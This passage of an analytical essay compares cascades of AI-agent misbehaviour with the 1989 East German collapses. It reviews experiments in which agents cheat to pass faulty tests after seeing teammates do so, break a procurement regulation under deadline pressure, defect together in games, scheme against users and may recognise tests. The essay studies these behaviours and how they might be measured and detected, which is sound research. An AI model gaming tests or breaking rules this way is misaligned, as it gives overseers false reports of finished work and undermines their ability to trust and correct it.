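Splitting agents into small teams also makes local cascades more likely and a fleet-wide one less likely. If Fleet B's agents work in separate teams of 20, two defectors are enough to pass the tipping point, and there is about a 4% chance of that in any round. In a single group of 1,000, at least 75 agents would have to defect at once, which practically never happens. Experiments similar to the naming game show the same kind of pattern. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured the critical mass separately for each model in groups of 100 to 10,000 agents, and the outcomes became more predictable as the groups grew. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), single copies of Llama preferred one word of a pair, while groups of six or more settled on the other.

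### Telling agents what others have done

Researchers can test AI agents much as the Hong Kong experiment tested students, by randomly varying what they learn about others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that only cheating could pass, and told them not to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those whose shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

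Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained none, 86% when it contained one and 94% when it contained three. Nearly all of the effect came from the first example, whereas Fleet B responds weakly at first and then more steeply. If a real fleet responds like Vaid's agents, cheating needs almost no critical mass to spread among the agents that see it.

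Agents could learn from the record that a teammate had cheated successfully and how to do it. To separate the effects of the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it, but this fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even after the approval was reversed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

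Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put three copies of a model in a team with a scripted fourth agent and gave the copies similarly impossible tasks. The fourth agent said it had cheated, said it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing. Across seven models, 63% of the copies cheated when the fourth agent said nothing, 66% when it said it had cheated, and 56% when it said it had reported the test. The results varied widely between models.

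| Model | Cheated with a silent teammate | Cheated with an honest teammate | Cheated with a cheating teammate | Read the teammate's message | Passed the faulty test before the teammate spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 20% |
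| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86% |

DeepSeek's agents followed their teammate in both directions, which makes them the closest to Fleet B. The two Claude models resemble Fleet A with a cheating rate of zero. Gemini also resembles Fleet A, but with a rate near 100%. Almost all its agents read the message before they had cheated, and then cheated regardless of its content. GPT-5.6 Sol's result can't show whether the message influences its agents, because none of them read it.

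The honest teammate's effect on DeepSeek complicates the case for cutting communication, because agents also pass on warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread through groups of agents, found that these ideas failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned. But in Vaid's teams, warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. After one warning, 82% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 20% when it had no label.

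Researchers at Meta and Duke University have derived a condition for when a cheat grows. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, each agent looks at k examples of earlier work that passed the tests. If a small share x of that work contains a cheat, an agent has a chance of about kx of seeing exactly one. Let θ be the chance that it then cheats too, and u the chance that it passes honestly without having seen a cheat. The share of cheats in the next round is about Rx, where

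R = kθ / u.

The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.63 on easy tasks, where u = 80%, and 1.67 on hard tasks, where u = 30%. R is higher on hard tasks because there is less honest work to dilute the cheats, even if the agents are equally willing to copy a cheat in both cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro was above 1 on hard tasks when the code it saw contained comments justifying the cheat, and the cheat became more common from one agent to the next.

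R describes what happens when few agents are defecting, so it could miss Fleet B's tipping point. Below 5%, each extra percentage point of defection in Fleet B produces only 0.4 points more, which looks safe. To find where the response steepens, a tester would have to tell agents that a much larger share of agents is defecting. A few dozen runs per group would normally reveal a jump in defection from 1% to 30%, while detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take nearly 800.

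Agents may also be more careful when the news comes from other working agents than when it comes from an experimenter. *The Troy Moment* (2026) kept an impossible task fixed, varied what agents heard from their peers, and found that they typically checked a peer's claim before acting on it. If an agent acts because it has confirmed that a method works, the number of others using the method may not matter.

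### Copies, other models and shared cues

Randomised messages can identify Fleet B, but a fleet that ignores them could be either A or C. To find out which, a tester needs to change what the agents have in common.

One way to separate shared causes from influence is to compare copies of a model with models that had different training. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two copies of one model failed 39% and 37% of the same 6,000 missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of missions, but both failed on 36%. Pairs from different vendors also failed together far more often than chance would predict, though the link was weaker. Some missions are presumably harder for every model, and one agent's failure may cause the next agent's when they work in sequence. A fuller test would compare four groups: copies and different models, each with and without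 communication. If copies that cannot communicate fail together more often than chance would predict, they must have a shared cause, and any further rise in joint failures when they can communicate is evidence of influence.

Finding models that are really different takes more than buying from several companies, as Kim and Garg's work on correlated errors showed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that auditors should measure how similarly the models behave and check that measure against actual failures, rather than rely on the number of providers.

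The other way is to vary the cue. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, but they cost nearly twice as much as the others. With neutral wording and a small fine, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash chose a certified supplier at least 84% of the time. When the employee said the purchase was urgent, those rates fell to 9% and 0%, and none of the other ten models exceeded 9%.

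This is close to Fleet C's behaviour. If a company's purchasing assistants all faced the same deadline one afternoon, most would start breaking the rule at the same time. For some of the twelve models, the deadline made little difference because they already broke the rule most of the time under that wording. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks restored Qwen's compliance to 100% but left DeepSeek V3.2's at 0%.

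Okamoto and colleagues also told the models how other companies had fared. News that a company had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of the twelve models. News that a company had been fined had larger effects, raising Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. But a fine also gives information about the risk of punishment, so the models may have been responding to enforcement rather than to what other companies did.

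A cue to cheat can be as small as one sentence. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents cheated when they could see no cheating by teammates but their instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. An experimenter who had added the sentence and the teammates together would have attributed the sentence's effect to the group. Any test of influence therefore has to change what agents learn about others while keeping the instructions the same, and then change the instructions while keeping that information the same.

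### Measuring disposition and order

An agent's behaviour alone may not show whether other agents changed its inclinations or only made it willing to act on those it already had. In Kuran's theory, the people who follow the first marchers were already discontented. *Would we see it coming?*, an essay that applies Kuran's model to AI agents, makes the same distinction. In its example, 15% of agents are misaligned from the start, and only their willingness to show it spreads.

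Researchers can sometimes look for an inclination inside a model. Vaid trained a probe, a simple measure of a model's internal activity, to detect when Llama-3.1-8B was reading a statement that permitted cheating. On a scale where 0 is the reading for an agent working alone and 1 is the reading after explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, the model is small, and a sense of permission is not the same as a wish to cheat. To test Kuran's idea, researchers would need to probe for the inclination itself before agents heard about one another. A reading that was already high in quiet runs would mean the agents were holding back, while one that rose only after they saw others cheat would mean the others had changed them.

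An agent's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but its reliability as evidence varies between models. In Okamoto and colleagues' study, 96% of violations came with reasoning that mentioned the regulation. The share that didn't mention it ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant. A model that rarely breaks rules can therefore still be one of the hardest to catch by reading its reasoning.

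Time-stamped logs can rule out influence when they show that the supposed cause came after the behavior. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the scripted teammate spoke only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents and 68% of Kimi's had already written code that passed the faulty test. A researcher who had only a list of which agents cheated might have thought these agents were following the teammate. Ozer and colleagues suggest that a peer influences only models that have not yet decided whether to cheat, which fits DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol but not Gemini. Hardly any of Gemini's agents had cheated by that point, yet an honest teammate made no difference.

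The logs would also have to show what each agent read, as they did for the mailboxes in the Hugging Face break-in.

### What is easier than in 1989, and what is harder

The largest advantage of studying AI agents over studying 1989 is that researchers can repeat events. Nobody can replay 9 October in Leipzig with a smaller crowd, but Vaid ran 12 networks of 256 agents from the same starting point, varying who was connected to whom and whether honest agents posted warnings. Researchers can also keep every message and randomly assign what each agent sees, which removes the reflection problem and homophily. The experiments are cheap too. Ozer and colleagues' main experiment cost about $51 in model fees, plus $26 for the AI models that classified the agents' texts.

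But repeated runs provide less evidence than they appear to. The failures of the two copies in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* had a correlation of about 0.9. At that correlation, the formula that reduced the six collapses of 1989 to one or two independent cases implies that 1,000 copies on one mission would provide little more evidence than a single copy. To learn how often a model misbehaves, testers need many different situations more than many runs.

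AI models are in one respect harder to read than East Germans were. East Germans could lie to pollsters, but they could not all recognise a poll disguised as an ordinary conversation. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and a fleet that recognises one may respond differently than it would at work. To reduce this risk, Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in an ordinary-looking office chat. This helps, but it doesn't show that the models didn't recognise the test.

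A tipping point measured on one model may also be wrong for its successor. When Hu and colleagues showed agents ten examples of one kind of cheat, 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions used it, but only 17% of Claude Opus 5's did. People's thresholds in East Germany changed too, but a company can replace all its agents in a day, changing every agent's threshold at once.

Testers also can't sample a real crisis. In Christiano's scenario, systems defect when people can no longer recover from a joint failure, and no laboratory can create that condition. Testers can simulate a crisis, but the agents may respond to it as a test. This matters most for Fleet C, because its cue might be something that has never happened.

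Companies hold the logs of the agent fleets that matter. Vaid and Ozer and colleagues have complete records because they created their own agents, but those agents had no customers and no history. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI for access. Historians can read much of what the Stasi kept because its files outlived the East German government. Companies have no general obligation to keep their agents' logs for later researchers.

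### What a quiet record shows

If 1,000 varied and independent test runs produce no misbehaviour, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. That is evidence about disposition, and it rules out a Fleet A that misbehaves often.

A clean record is weak evidence about the other fleets. After the retraining described above, Fleet B would have a clean record and a tipping point at 8.75%. Fleet C is quiet until its cue appears. If the cue appears on one random day a year, a two-month record will miss it about 85% of the time.

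*Would we see it coming?* goes further and argues that the overall rate of misbehaviour is no guide to stability, because hidden misalignment keeps the observed rate at zero until the cascade begins. That is true in its model, where no agent acts before the spark that starts it. A company may learn more by also tracking isolated agents. In Fleet B, the misbehaviour rate is about 1.7% among agents that can see one another and 1% among those that can't. A company with a large fleet could detect this difference with about 4,600 runs in each group, provided it assigns agents to the groups at random.

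The essay also argues that the warning period shrinks when agents are more alike or can see one another's actions sooner. In its simulations, greater transparency between agents speeds up a cascade but always leaves some warning if their thresholds differ. If so, connecting agents so that they can supervise one another also gives a human supervisor less warning.

A rise in recorded incidents can also mislead. Ozer and colleagues forbade agents to discuss their tasks and told half the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents broke the rule, compared with 3.2% in the others. But across all the teams, most of the forbidden posts pointed out a faulty test, and some were addressed to the team leader. Someone who only counted violations would have mistaken honest reporting for growing defiance.

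### Who has run or proposed these tests

Some of this work comes from AI companies, including Hu and colleagues' experiments at Meta. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of groups of Claude agents. When 30 copies started on a shared project at once, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic attributes this kind of conformity to the agents' shared model and circumstances, and expects agents in real use to vary more. But the players could also talk to one another, so the game alone can't rule out that they influenced each other.

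Ozer and colleagues, Okamoto and colleagues, and Vaid are university researchers who rented access to the models for their experiments. Vaid's experiment comes closest to a full set of tests because it varies the number of cheaters, the approval and the instructions, and compares several models, but Vaid used the probe on only one small open model. The best-documented outside audit is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which took place after the event.

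Policy organisations have concentrated on warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators, including scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned), and separates these possible signs from documented cases. A companion piece, *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, says that some of the seven have already appeared in experiments or real use. This is a sensible way to organise reports, but a documented case of scheming could come from any of the three fleets. The list would be more useful if each entry also recorded whether the agent had been in contact with others and what cue preceded the act.

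A study by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, backed by the government's AI institute, found a sharp rise over six months in chatbots scheming against users, according to Common Dreams. Growth in use alone could cause such a rise. If three times as many people use agents and the rate per run stays at 1%, incidents triple. Other possible causes include new models with worse dispositions, more use for risky tasks, users noticing more incidents, and agents copying one another.

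### Does the comparison with 1989 mislead?

One objection is that nobody has shown that AI systems have anything like the hidden preferences of East Germans. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and argues that many of the methods used to study scheming are not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. *Would we see it coming?* concedes that no existing evidence supports its central premise, that agents conceal their preferences and respond to signs that others are revealing theirs. The model also assumes that agents have lasting preferences and value being true to them. If they don't, they get no integrity payoff, and Kuran's explanation of why anyone goes first doesn't apply to them.

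Another objection is that East German protesters remembered earlier marches, whereas AI agents may not remember earlier tasks. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, where cheating had reached 30% on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. An AI cascade may therefore end when the task does, unless agents share a lasting memory or developers train new models on the results.

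The most practical objection to comparing AI defection with the 1989 collapses is that the comparison suggests the wrong remedy. The idea of a cascade directs attention to contact between agents, but a deadline or a sentence in the instructions can make every copy of a model defect at once, without any contact between them. A company with the Leipzig protests in mind may cut off communication between its agents when they needed different training.

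These objections count more against the theory of hidden preferences than against the tests. Researchers can randomise what agents hear, change the cue and check the order of events without assuming that an agent wants anything. The 1989 record is still a useful warning, because scholars without such tests have argued for decades over evidence that fits both explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents respond to how many others have defected, as the threshold models require, or only to the methods those others have shown them. Ozer and colleagues' agents had different tasks and could not copy a solution, yet those that cheated after the teammate's admission were four times as likely to call cheating normal, often describing it as the team's practice. But the teammate had also mentioned how it cheated, and in one of Vaid's experiments it made no difference to lone agents whether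 a working cheat came with no author or from an accepted teammate.

A clearer test would copy the Hong Kong design and tell agents only what share of the others have defected, not how they did it. If agents told that 20% have defected carry on as before, the fleet has no thresholds in Granovetter's sense, and its company should worry more about shared files and tools than about news of defections. If they start to defect, the fleet has something close to Fleet B's curve, and the company can estimate its tipping point.
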